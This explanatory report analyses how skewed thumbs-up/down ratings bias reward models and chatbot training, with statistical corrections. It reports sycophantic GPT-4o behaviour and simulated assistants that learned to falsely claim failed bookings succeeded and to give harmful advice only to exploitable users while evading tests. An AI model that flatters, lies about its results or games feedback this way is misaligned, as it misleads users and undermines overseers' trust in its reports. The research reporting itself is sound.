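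Accuracy was 82.5% with 1,931 paid crowdworker labels and no user ratings, slightly higher than with about 80,000 user ratings. Adding the user ratings to those labels raised accuracy to 83.8%. With ten times as many crowdworker labels, adding the user ratings improved accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

This comparison favoured the crowdworkers' data, because crowdworkers' judgements were also used to score the models. A model that had learned perfectly what users like would still have lost points wherever users and crowdworkers disagreed. The results show that users' clicks are a poor substitute for crowdworkers' judgements, but not that the clicks are poor data in general.

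### Removing unreliable users

The method for cleaning the ratings comes from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). It relies on the idea that people who give one false label tend to give more. The developer splits the ratings into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and has the model predict the ratings in the remaining part. After repeating this for every part, the developer calculates the share of each user's ratings that contradict the predictions. If that share exceeds a chosen threshold, the developer removes all of that user's ratings.

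Ju and colleagues tested this on a simpler task, in which simulated users labelled messages as safe or unsafe. Half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. A classifier trained on all the labels had an error rate of 31%. The rate fell to 23% when the method removed suspicious users, and to 12% when it also removed suspicious individual labels from the remaining users. With perfect knowledge of the trolls, the rate would have been 8%. When every simulated user was honest, the method still removed some of them, and the error rate rose from 4% to 6%.

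It failed badly against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who submit only subtly offensive messages and mark all of them safe. With these trolls, the error rate rose from 21% to 38%. Ju and colleagues suspect that the model had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. Something similar could happen with a thumbs widget if an assistant's answers contain errors most users can't see. Nearly everyone who rates those answers would click thumbs-up, and the few who noticed the errors would look unreliable.

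The method may also treat thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differently. If the model predicts "good" for most messages, a user who dislikes everything will constantly contradict it and be removed from the data, while an equally careless user who likes everything will seldom contradict it and will stay in. Xu and colleagues don't break down the removed ratings by type, so it is unclear whether this happened with BlenderBot 3.

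When users click nothing, a developer could count their silence as approval or ignore it. Ju and colleagues also write that the effect of either choice is unclear. With BlenderBot 3, counting silence as approval would have labelled about 462,000 bad messages as good.

### From the ratings to a better chatbot

Xu and colleagues retrained a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 to see how useful each kind of data was. They trained it to imitate good messages in the usual way, and for bad ones they used the Cringe loss, which compares each word of the message with a likely alternative from the model's own predictions and makes the original word less probable.

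The table shows the share of new replies that the reward model scored as good, and how closely the replies overlapped with ones written by members of the research lab (an F1 score, where higher is better). Every row after the second also includes the public dialogue datasets.

| Data added to the original training | Scored as good | Overlap with experts' replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
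| Public dialogue datasets | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| All messages from users | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| All messages from the chatbot | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' likes and dislikes, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on user ratings | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from the full reward model, good messages only | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Labels from the full reward model, good and bad | 90.4% | 17.5 |
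| The same, with a second round of training | 94.5% | 17.8 |

Using the ratings directly helped a little on the first measure and hurt on the second. The ratings worked much better when the researchers first trained a reward model on them and used it to label all the messages, including those users had left unrated. This gives the chatbot far more examples and may reduce the effect of some careless clicks, but it also spreads any consistent bias in the ratings to millions of labels.

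The full reward model, which had also learned from crowdworkers and public safety datasets, did only slightly better on the first measure. Its scores deserve some suspicion, because the same model supplied the training labels and then marked the results. The overlap with experts' replies is a more independent check, and there the bad examples made a visible difference: 17.5 with them and 16.6 without. An interface that discourages complaints could therefore cost a developer useful training data. (The last row's 94.5% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 90.4%.)

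Xu and colleagues then applied the approach to the full 175-billion-parameter chatbot and called the result BlenderBot 3x. In this case they filtered only the positive feedback, discarding positive examples from users who had sent unsafe messages. On 213 conversations, crowdworkers judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, up from 85.3% for the old one.

Users of the public site also rated the new model higher. Across 957 conversations, they liked 3.47% of its messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old model. Likes therefore made up 71% of the new model's ratings and 57% of the old model's.

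The reasons users selected for disliking a message were less dependable than their overall ratings. Users complained of nonsense in 0.52% of the new model's messages, up from 0.38%, while crowdworkers found that nonsense had fallen from 4.6% to 2.5%. Users' complaints in any one category were probably a few dozen clicks at most, too few to track a particular fault. The ratings were good enough to show which model people preferred overall, but a team that used the selected reasons to decide what to fix could have worked on the wrong problem.

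### Replies in place of ratings

Users who didn't click a rating often kept talking, and their next message may show what they thought. In *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect user satisfaction, with and without access to that next message. On conversations in which paid workers had commented on every mistake, including the message raised balanced accuracy from about 75% to 95%. On 923 messages from the BlenderBot 3 site, where nobody had to comment, it raised balanced F1, a related measure, by less, from 64.8 to 71.2. Ordinary users' replies do contain information about the unrated messages, which are the majority, but much less than replies from people instructed to comment.

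In a later study, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used the released data without the thumbs ratings. They trained classifiers to predict how a user would respond to a message, for instance with a long reply or a joyful one. The smaller BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and the system chose the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked them for unwanted traits. The win margin below is the share of comparisons that the new reply won minus the share it lost.

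| What the classifier predicted | Win margin | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| The user replies at all | −1 point | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12 points | 17% | 12.5% |
| The user writes a joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6% |

Treating a user's departure as a negative rating brought no improvement and made the chatbot more controversial, possibly because provoking users can get them to reply again. Rewarding messages that drew long replies produced the largest gain but also more unfriendliness, since angry users may write at length. Rewarding messages that drew joyful replies gave the best balance, though Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects. A developer who uses behaviour instead of clicks therefore has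 to choose which behaviour to count, and that choice changes how the chatbot talks. The experiment doesn't show whether any of these signals would have brought the users' 48% closer to the crowdworkers' 82%.

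## How skewed ratings change the reward model and the assistant

A reward model trained on clicks learns only from answers that users rated. Given enough ratings, it can predict how often a rated answer gets a thumbs-up, but that may differ from how often the answer satisfies people. The response ratio determines the size of the difference.

### What the model learns from rated answers

The quantities *q*, *r*_up and *r*_down have so far mostly described a whole assistant, but they can also describe a single answer to a single prompt. In that case *q* is the share of users whom the answer would satisfy. The share of thumbs-up among the answer's ratings has the same form as before:

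P(up | rated) = *q·r*_up / ( *q·r*_up + (1−*q*)·*r*_down )

A reward model of this kind gives each answer a score, and the logistic function σ converts the score into a probability. Going the other way, the score is the logit of the probability, which is the natural logarithm of the odds: logit *p* = log( *p* / (1−*p*) ). Taking the logit of both sides of the formula splits it into two terms:

logit P(up | rated) = logit *q* + log( *r*_up / *r*_down )

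The developer wants the reward model to learn logit *q*. The other term equals −log κ and depends only on who clicks.

Like the formula for a whole assistant, this derivation assumes that clicks match satisfaction, so polite thumbs-ups for bad answers would add another error. It also assumes the model has enough data to learn the true shares. A real reward model is trained on few ratings of any one answer and generalises from similar answers, so it mostly learns the skew those answers have in common.

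If κ is the same for every answer, the extra term is a constant. If κ is 3, for example, an answer that satisfies 80% of users scores 0.29 instead of 1.39, and one that satisfies 60% scores −0.69 instead of 0.41. Both scores are too low by 1.10, so the better answer stays ahead by the same margin. Training an assistant depends on the differences between scores, so a constant skew does no harm to it. A company's dashboard could show 57% approval when the true figure is 80%, and its reward model could still be sound.

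### When the ratio depends on the answer

Problems arise when different kinds of answers attract different mixes of raters. Suppose a plain answer and a warm one each satisfy 800 of 1,000 users, but dissatisfied users are half as likely to complain about the warm one because complaining feels unkind.

| | Plain answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
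| *r*_up | 2% | 2% |
| *r*_down | 6% | 3% |
| Thumbs-up | 16 | 16 |
| Thumbs-down | 12 | 6 |
| Observed approval | 57% | 73% |
| Learned score | 0.29 | 0.98 |

The scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69, although the answers are equally good. A reward model can't distinguish this gap from a real difference in satisfaction using the ratings alone, because doubling *r*_up / *r*_down raises the score as much as doubling the odds that a user is satisfied. A warm answer that satisfied two thirds of users would therefore get the same score as the plain answer that satisfied four fifths.

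Length could have the same effect as tone if people hesitate to criticise an answer that looks like it took a lot of work. A friendly farewell could too, and Nie and colleagues reported it among the biases in Meta's thumbs-up models.

Differences in skew between topics do less harm in reinforcement learning, because it compares answers to the same prompt, and a skew that depends only on the prompt cancels out. They would mislead a developer who keeps every answer above a certain score as a training example. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that κ typically lies between 1.5 and 6 and varies by topic. At those extremes, an answer that satisfies 50% of users on one topic would get the same score as an answer that satisfies 80% on another.

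An assistant has only partial control over position in the conversation. It can't change how many turns have already passed, but it can prompt the moment when people tend to click by saying goodbye.

A follow-up form can also make the ratio depend on the answer. In the earlier example, users clicked thumbs-up on 2% of good answers and thumbs-down on 9% of severe failures, with or without the form, but the form reduced complaints about mild failures from 5% to 1%. If one answer severely fails one user in ten and satisfies the rest, an answer with only mild failures has to satisfy 83% of users to get the same score without the form, but only 50% with it. The rates are invented, but they show how a form that deters small complaints could train a reward model to overrate answers that slightly disappoint half of their readers.

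The result is different if the developer counts every unrated answer as a 0, as Meta did with heart reactions. If only satisfied users give hearts, the model learns *q·r*_up, the chance that an answer gets a heart. Dissatisfied users' clicking habits, and any form that affects them, no longer matter. But satisfied users' habits matter as much as before, and doubling the chance that a satisfied user clicks doubles the predicted chance of a heart.

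### From a gap in scores to a change in behaviour

If developers trained an assistant only to earn high scores, it could drift into strange or ungrammatical text that the reward model happened to score highly. They usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

average reward − β · KL( trained assistant ‖ starting model )

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained assistant's probabilities for its possible answers have moved from the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so a lower β lets the assistant move further from the starting model to increase its reward.

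The best possible solution to this problem has a known formula, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, use in their analysis of training methods. If π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *r* is the reward, the trained assistant's probability is:

π*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β ) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's. The warm answer's reward exceeds the plain one's by log 2, so training multiplies the odds of the warm answer against the plain one by:

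exp( log 2 / β ) = 2^(1/β)

At β = 0.5 the odds of the warm answer rise fourfold, and at β = 0.1 they rise 1,024-fold, while user satisfaction stays the same. If these are the only two answers and the starting model gives each half the time, the trained model gives the warm one 80% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. If the starting model gives the warm answer 1% of the time, the trained model gives it about 4% of the time at β = 0.5 and about 91% at β = 0.1.

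Both values of β are realistic. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest 0.1 as a default for their own training method, where β has a similar effect, and up to 0.5 for models that already perform well. But the formula describes training that reaches its theoretical optimum, and developers often stop sooner. They also combine the thumbs score with other rewards. If it has weight *w* in the total, the factor becomes 2^(*w*/β), so a weight of 0.1 at β = 0.1 would only double the odds. Another reward that is higher for the plain answer could cancel even that.

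Training amplifies real differences in the same way, which is why developers use it. A plain answer that satisfied 95% of users would still outscore the warm one at 80%, and at β = 0.1 the odds of the assistant giving the plain answer rather than the warm one would rise more than 5,000-fold. A skew in the ratings matters most when the competing answers are close in quality.

With best-of-*n*, the size of the score gap may hardly matter. If the answers otherwise score the same, the system returns a warm answer whenever the batch contains one. If one answer in ten is warm, that happens 34% of the time with four answers and 81% with sixteen.

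Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap between reward model scores for agreeing and correcting responses predicts how best-of-*n* changes sycophancy. For questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others, where corrections scored higher on average.

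Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that ratings produce more sycophantic rewards when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. A user who holds a misconception would tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. With a thumbs widget, the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt.

### Training on thumbs without a reward model

Some methods train the assistant on the ratings directly. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) for single answers labeled only good or bad, for example with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

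For each rated answer, KTO calculates *r* = log( π / π_ref ), which is positive if the answer has become more likely during training. It compares *r* with a reference point *z*₀, an estimate of how far the model has drifted overall, and gives the example one of two values:

λ_D · σ( β(*r* − *z*₀) ) for a thumbs-up

λ_U · σ( β(*z*₀ − *r*) ) for a thumbs-down

Training adjusts the model to increase the total value, which makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. The weights λ_D and λ_U (for "desirable" and "undesirable") control how much each kind of rating counts. If there are *n*_D good examples and *n*_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing weights so that λ_D·*n*_D is between 1 and 1.5 times λ_U·*n*_U. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, each thumbs-up would count 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. They recommend giving the bad examples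 more total weight than the good ones for tasks such as preventing toxic answers, where avoiding bad outputs matters more.

The weights work well when the imbalance is unrelated to content. In one experiment, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples at random and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate, and a 7-billion-parameter model still outperformed one trained with DPO. Because the discarding was random, it was equivalent to lowering *r*_up by the same proportion for every answer, which is the constant skew that leaves rankings intact.

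Weights can't repair a skew that varies with the answer, because they depend only on which thumb the user clicked. The plain and warm answers together received 32 thumbs-ups and 18 thumbs-downs. To balance the totals, the developer could count each thumbs-down as 1.78 points. Both answers would then have 16 points in their favour, but the plain one would have 21.3 against it and the warm one 10.7. KTO would start by making the plain answer less likely and the warm one more likely, although they satisfy the same number of people.

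At the other end of the recommended range, each thumbs-down would count as about 1.19. Both answers would then have positive net points, but the warm answer would have five times as many. A classifier has the same problem, because reweighting the thumbs adds a constant to all of its scores and leaves the gap of log 2 unchanged.

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) showed in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* that training a classifier on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with its logit as the reward, also lowers an upper bound on the loss that DPO minimises. This helps explain why single ratings can substitute for comparisons. However, the argument requires the thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs to come from the same mix of prompts. An assistant that writes well and codes badly would break this requirement, because its thumbs-ups would come from writing prompts and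 its thumbs-downs from coding prompts.

To correct for this, Jung and colleagues weighted each thumbs-down by how typical its prompt was of the thumbs-up data, using a small text classifier to estimate the weights. They assumed that the mismatch depended only on the prompt. Complaints about a warm answer and a plain answer to the same prompt therefore get the same weight, and the skew between them remains. Their experiments couldn't have revealed this weakness, because the researchers created the thumbs from existing helpfulness scores rather than from users deciding whether to click. Removing the skew would require a separate estimate of κ for each kind of answer, which the ratings alone don't provide.

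KTO largely ignores examples that strongly contradict what the model has already learned. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that this protects it from mislabelled data but can also make it ignore difficult, important data. A rare complaint about a kind of answer that users usually praise could be either kind of data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user ratings contributing to a change in an assistant is the GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The company published two accounts of it, and the fuller one is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

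OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring that included user feedback, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

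The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

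The weighted reward in the KL example shows how this could happen without any change in the ratings. A skew towards agreement can be harmless while a stronger reward opposes it, but start to change the assistant when that reward's relative weight falls. Without the weights, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed.

In its first, shorter account, OpenAI put more blame on feedback. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It also treated thumbs ratings as routine, whereas in the second account it called the thumbs reward an addition and didn't explain how it had used the ratings before.

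OpenAI's checks before the release failed. The model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results, the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though some were more concerned with its tone and style than with sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

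OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The company was therefore testing the model partly with the same kind of feedback used to train it. If agreeable answers get more thumbs-ups or fewer thumbs-downs than they deserve, the same skew raises both their reward in training and the model's results in the test. The testers' impressions came from a different source, so testers could notice a problem that didn't show up in the ratings.

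OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

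Neither account mentions the menu that opens after a thumbs-down, or whether satisfied users left ratings more or less often than dissatisfied ones. Users may simply have preferred the agreeable answers, in which case the thumbs would have recorded their opinions correctly. The episode is good evidence that using user ratings as a reward is risky, but it doesn't measure any effect of the interface.

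Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a contribution from memory more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models and found that placing a user profile directly before a question, with no further training, increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

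### Live and simulated experiments

In a more controlled test with real users, published by Meta, Han and colleagues trained three versions of the Meta AI chatbot that differed only in how much weight the training gave to the predicted chance of a heart. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
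|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The model with the highest weight sometimes produced repeated goodbyes, even when users typed gibberish. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores also fell in both versions. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness and safety as largely maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. Their description fits the lower-weight version better.

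Hearts are also so rare that a 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more per million messages. The messages without hearts provide no direct evidence that people were happier.

Still, hearts seem to partly reflect satisfaction. People who gave them to a larger share of messages on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI in their second week, and thumbs-ups showed a similar but weaker pattern. Before anyone trained a chatbot to maximise hearts, the reward model's average score closely tracked changes in the rate of hearts across ten versions of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.95). The experiment can't show how much of the later gain in hearts came from happier users and how much from responses that were better at prompting a click.

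Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated training with fewer restraints in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with extreme political views.

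In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. The user's click matched their satisfaction at the time, but that satisfaction was based on a lie. For cases like this, *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators a simulated outcome of the assistant's advice before they give feedback.

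Williams and colleagues then simulated therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. The assistant learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful advice while treating the others properly. The KL formula helps explain why a small minority can matter. It applies to each prompt separately, so good ratings from one kind of user don't necessarily protect another kind if the assistant can tell the two apart. The harmful advice would hardly change an average across all users, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect it.

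Adding safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying to steering users away from booking. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

The researchers chose settings in which they expected problems, and they acknowledge that one of the four was unrealistic. No real people took part. The experiments show that ordinary training on thumbs ratings can produce a model that finds and exploits bad feedback, but they provide little evidence about how much bad feedback real users give.

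El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar trade-off when they trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models had instructions to remain truthful. The audiences were customers and voters, so the results are only indirectly relevant to people rating their own assistant.

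### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

Even if every user rated every answer, approval and accuracy could still diverge. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to one of four versions of the same model. Half the participants discussed policy questions with it, and half used it for feedback on emails they had written. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more sycophantic, and one to be less sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

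In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Everyone in the study answered the questions about their experience, so self-selection among raters can't explain the lower ratings. In the logit formula, the problem is in *q* itself, so a perfect estimate of κ would not remove it.

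Participants in the study did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Training on their ratings might therefore have discouraged the assistant from becoming more candid without making it much more flattering.

Other preference data also favours agreement, which is a further reason not to blame ratings for everything. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human comparisons and measured how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less so. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data from crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements from five countries. Agreement was often most popular where it was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a correct fact.

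The exceptions are important for products that rely on their own users for feedback. When someone made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred less agreeable answers. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three collections to a thumbs widget, because its voters judge answers to their own prompts. This difference fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, though the collections also differ in their prompts and participants.

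Much sycophancy also appears before any preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of training on three measures of sycophancy. After training on written examples, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest later increase came during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, when one model's tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

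The preference stage in these models used pairs of answers, so the results don't show what a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have added. They do show that developers need to measure an assistant's flattery before and after adding such a reward, because a finished assistant may have learned most of its flattery from the examples its developers chose.

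## Correcting skewed ratings with statistics

Companies can try to correct skewed ratings after collecting them. The standard tool is inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to ratings that users were less likely to give. A rating that had a 1% chance of being given counts as 100 ratings, because about 99 similar answers went unrated. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes the weighted data as a pseudo-population with no missing data.

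The method works well on the earlier example of an assistant that writes 9,000 emails and fixes 1,000 pieces of code. Users were satisfied with 86% of the answers, but the dashboard showed 70% because a code fix was nine times as likely to get a rating as an email was.

| | Emails | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | 81 and 9 | 45 and 45 |
| Chance of a rating | 90 / 9,000 = 1% | 90 / 1,000 = 9% |
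| Weight of each rating | 1 / 0.01 = 100 | 1 / 0.09 = 11.1 |
| Weighted thumbs-up | 8,100 | 500 |
| Weighted thumbs-down | 900 | 500 |

The weighted thumbs-up total 8,600 out of 10,000, or 86%. The earlier calculation, which averaged the two tasks' approval rates weighted by their number of answers, is called post-stratification and gives the same result.

Both methods fail if satisfied and dissatisfied users of the same topic click at different rates. Suppose dissatisfied users are three times as likely to click in both topics, so that 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users click for emails, and 6% and 18% for code. The company now receives 81 thumbs-up and 27 thumbs-down for emails, and 30 and 90 for code, for a raw approval figure of 49%. Weighting by the response rates in the logs, 1.2% for emails and 12% for code, raises the figure to 70%, still 16 points below the true 86%.

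Weighting has removed the difference between topics, but dissatisfied users are still more likely to click than satisfied ones. To recover 86%, the company would have to weight each thumbs-up on an email by 100 and each thumbs-down by 33, and it can't calculate those weights from clicks alone. Dividing code into smaller topics wouldn't help if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to click in every one.

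### Weighting in recommender systems

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought the method to recommender systems, which predict how much people will like films or songs. They wanted to measure a system's average prediction error over all pairs of users and items, although users had rated only some of them. If *P* is the chance that a user rates an item, the estimate is:

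( 1 / number of pairs ) · Σ ( error / *P* ), summed over the rated pairs

This weighting is correct on average because a pair with a 5% chance of being rated enters the sum one time in 20 and counts 20 times when it does. But it works only if every pair has some chance of being rated. If the most disappointed users always leave without clicking, no weight can recover their opinions.

In one test, researchers filled in a complete table of film ratings, then revealed 5% of it, with high ratings more likely to be revealed. They compared a system that mistook some one-star films for five-star films with one that did the same with some four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimates from the revealed ratings alone were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse system look more accurate, because few of those ratings were for films people hated. The weighted estimates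 averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

The researchers knew each *P* in that test because they had set it themselves. For the Yahoo! Music ratings they had to estimate it, and they used the same kind of calculation as Marlin and colleagues:

P(rated | *r* stars) = P(*r* stars | rated) · P(rated) / P(*r* stars)

Volunteered ratings supply every term on the right-hand side except the last, the share of all songs that listeners would give *r* stars. Schnabel and colleagues estimated that share from 5% of the ratings of randomly chosen songs, about 2,700 ratings. Weighting then cut the mean squared error of predictions on the other 95% from 1.891 to 0.989.

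They also tried the method without random ratings, on data from 290 online workers shopping for a coat. They estimated the chance of a rating from characteristics of the shopper and the coat, such as age group and colour. The error fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the larger gain came on the dataset where they could estimate how the chance of a rating depended on the rating itself.

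Weighting also makes estimates less stable. If satisfied users have a 0.5% chance of clicking, each of their ratings counts as 200, and so does each accidental click. Schnabel and colleagues reduced this instability by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs, which introduces a small bias. In their simulations, weighting with poorly estimated chances always measured a system's error at least as accurately as no weighting.

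### Choosing a value for κ

Without a random sample, a company has to assume something about who clicks. If it assumes a response ratio κ, it can estimate the true odds of satisfaction by multiplying the observed odds by κ. With 16 thumbs-up and 12 thumbs-down, estimated approval is 57% if κ is 1, 67% if it is 1.5, 80% if it is 3 and 89% if it is 6.

A cautious company would report that whole range. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a similar approach to training recommender systems, in which researchers set a limit on how wrong the estimated chances could be, then train for the worst case within it.

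Morandi and Viswanathan went further and built the assumptions into a statistical model that produces a single estimate with an interval around it. Their simulation, whose raw results appeared earlier, started from 5,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four AI-written answers to each prompt. They counted an answer as good if GPT-4 gave it at least 7 out of 10. A clustering program sorted the prompts by meaning into 18 topics but could not place nearly half of them, so the researchers kept 10,232 of the 20,000 answers.

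They then simulated the clicks. In each topic, satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of rating an answer, and dissatisfied users were 1 to 10 times as likely to rate one. Every simulated user who clicked rated the answer truthfully. The table compares the estimates with the true quality of 62.5%.

| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26.2% | – |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | – |
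| Bayesian model, response rates vary only by topic | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Bayesian model, one *r*_up and one *r*_down for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Bayesian model, *r*_up and *r*_down vary by topic, weak assumptions | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
| The same model with informed assumptions about *r*_up and κ | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the data to narrow it. The informed model's prior for *r*_up was centred on 7%, and its prior for κ on 2.5. Both allowed a good deal of variation, with κ mostly between 1.4 and 4.6. The researchers used no informative prior for quality, because that would have nearly put the answer into the model.

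Only the informed model's interval contained the true value. In 50 repeats of the simulation with new response rates, its interval always contained the true value, although its central estimate was too low in 45 of them. The model in which response rates vary only by topic produced intervals that were typically only 6 points wide and never contained the true value. It predicted the observed ratings almost as well as the informed model, so a company choosing between the two by their fit to its data would have had little reason to reject the wrong one.

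The researchers also varied the strength of the skew. They drew κ so that low values were more common than high ones, with a median at the square root of the maximum. The last three columns show each method's error in percentage points.

| Maximum κ | Median κ | Raw share | Weighting by topic | Informed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
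| 30 | 5.5 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The informed model did best when the typical κ was close to its assumed 2.5. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the informed model corrected for a skew that didn't exist and did worse than the raw ratings. Weighting by topic was almost exact in that case. A company that doesn't know κ can't tell which case applies to its own ratings.

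### Where the corrected figure comes from

A rough calculation that ignores differences between topics shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. In the main simulation, users rated 16.7% of answers and 26.2% of the ratings were positive, so 4.4% of all answers received a thumbs-up. That share equals *q·r*_up, so dividing it by the assumed *r*_up of 7% gives a quality of 62%, almost exactly the true value. Using only the assumed κ of 2.5 gives 47%, and the model's estimate of 55% is between the two.

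The assumed *r*_up of 7% worked so well because it is also the average of the range from which the simulation drew its response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan say they calibrated this value on the simulator. With the same clicks, assuming an *r*_up of 5% would have given 87%, and assuming 10% would have given 44%.

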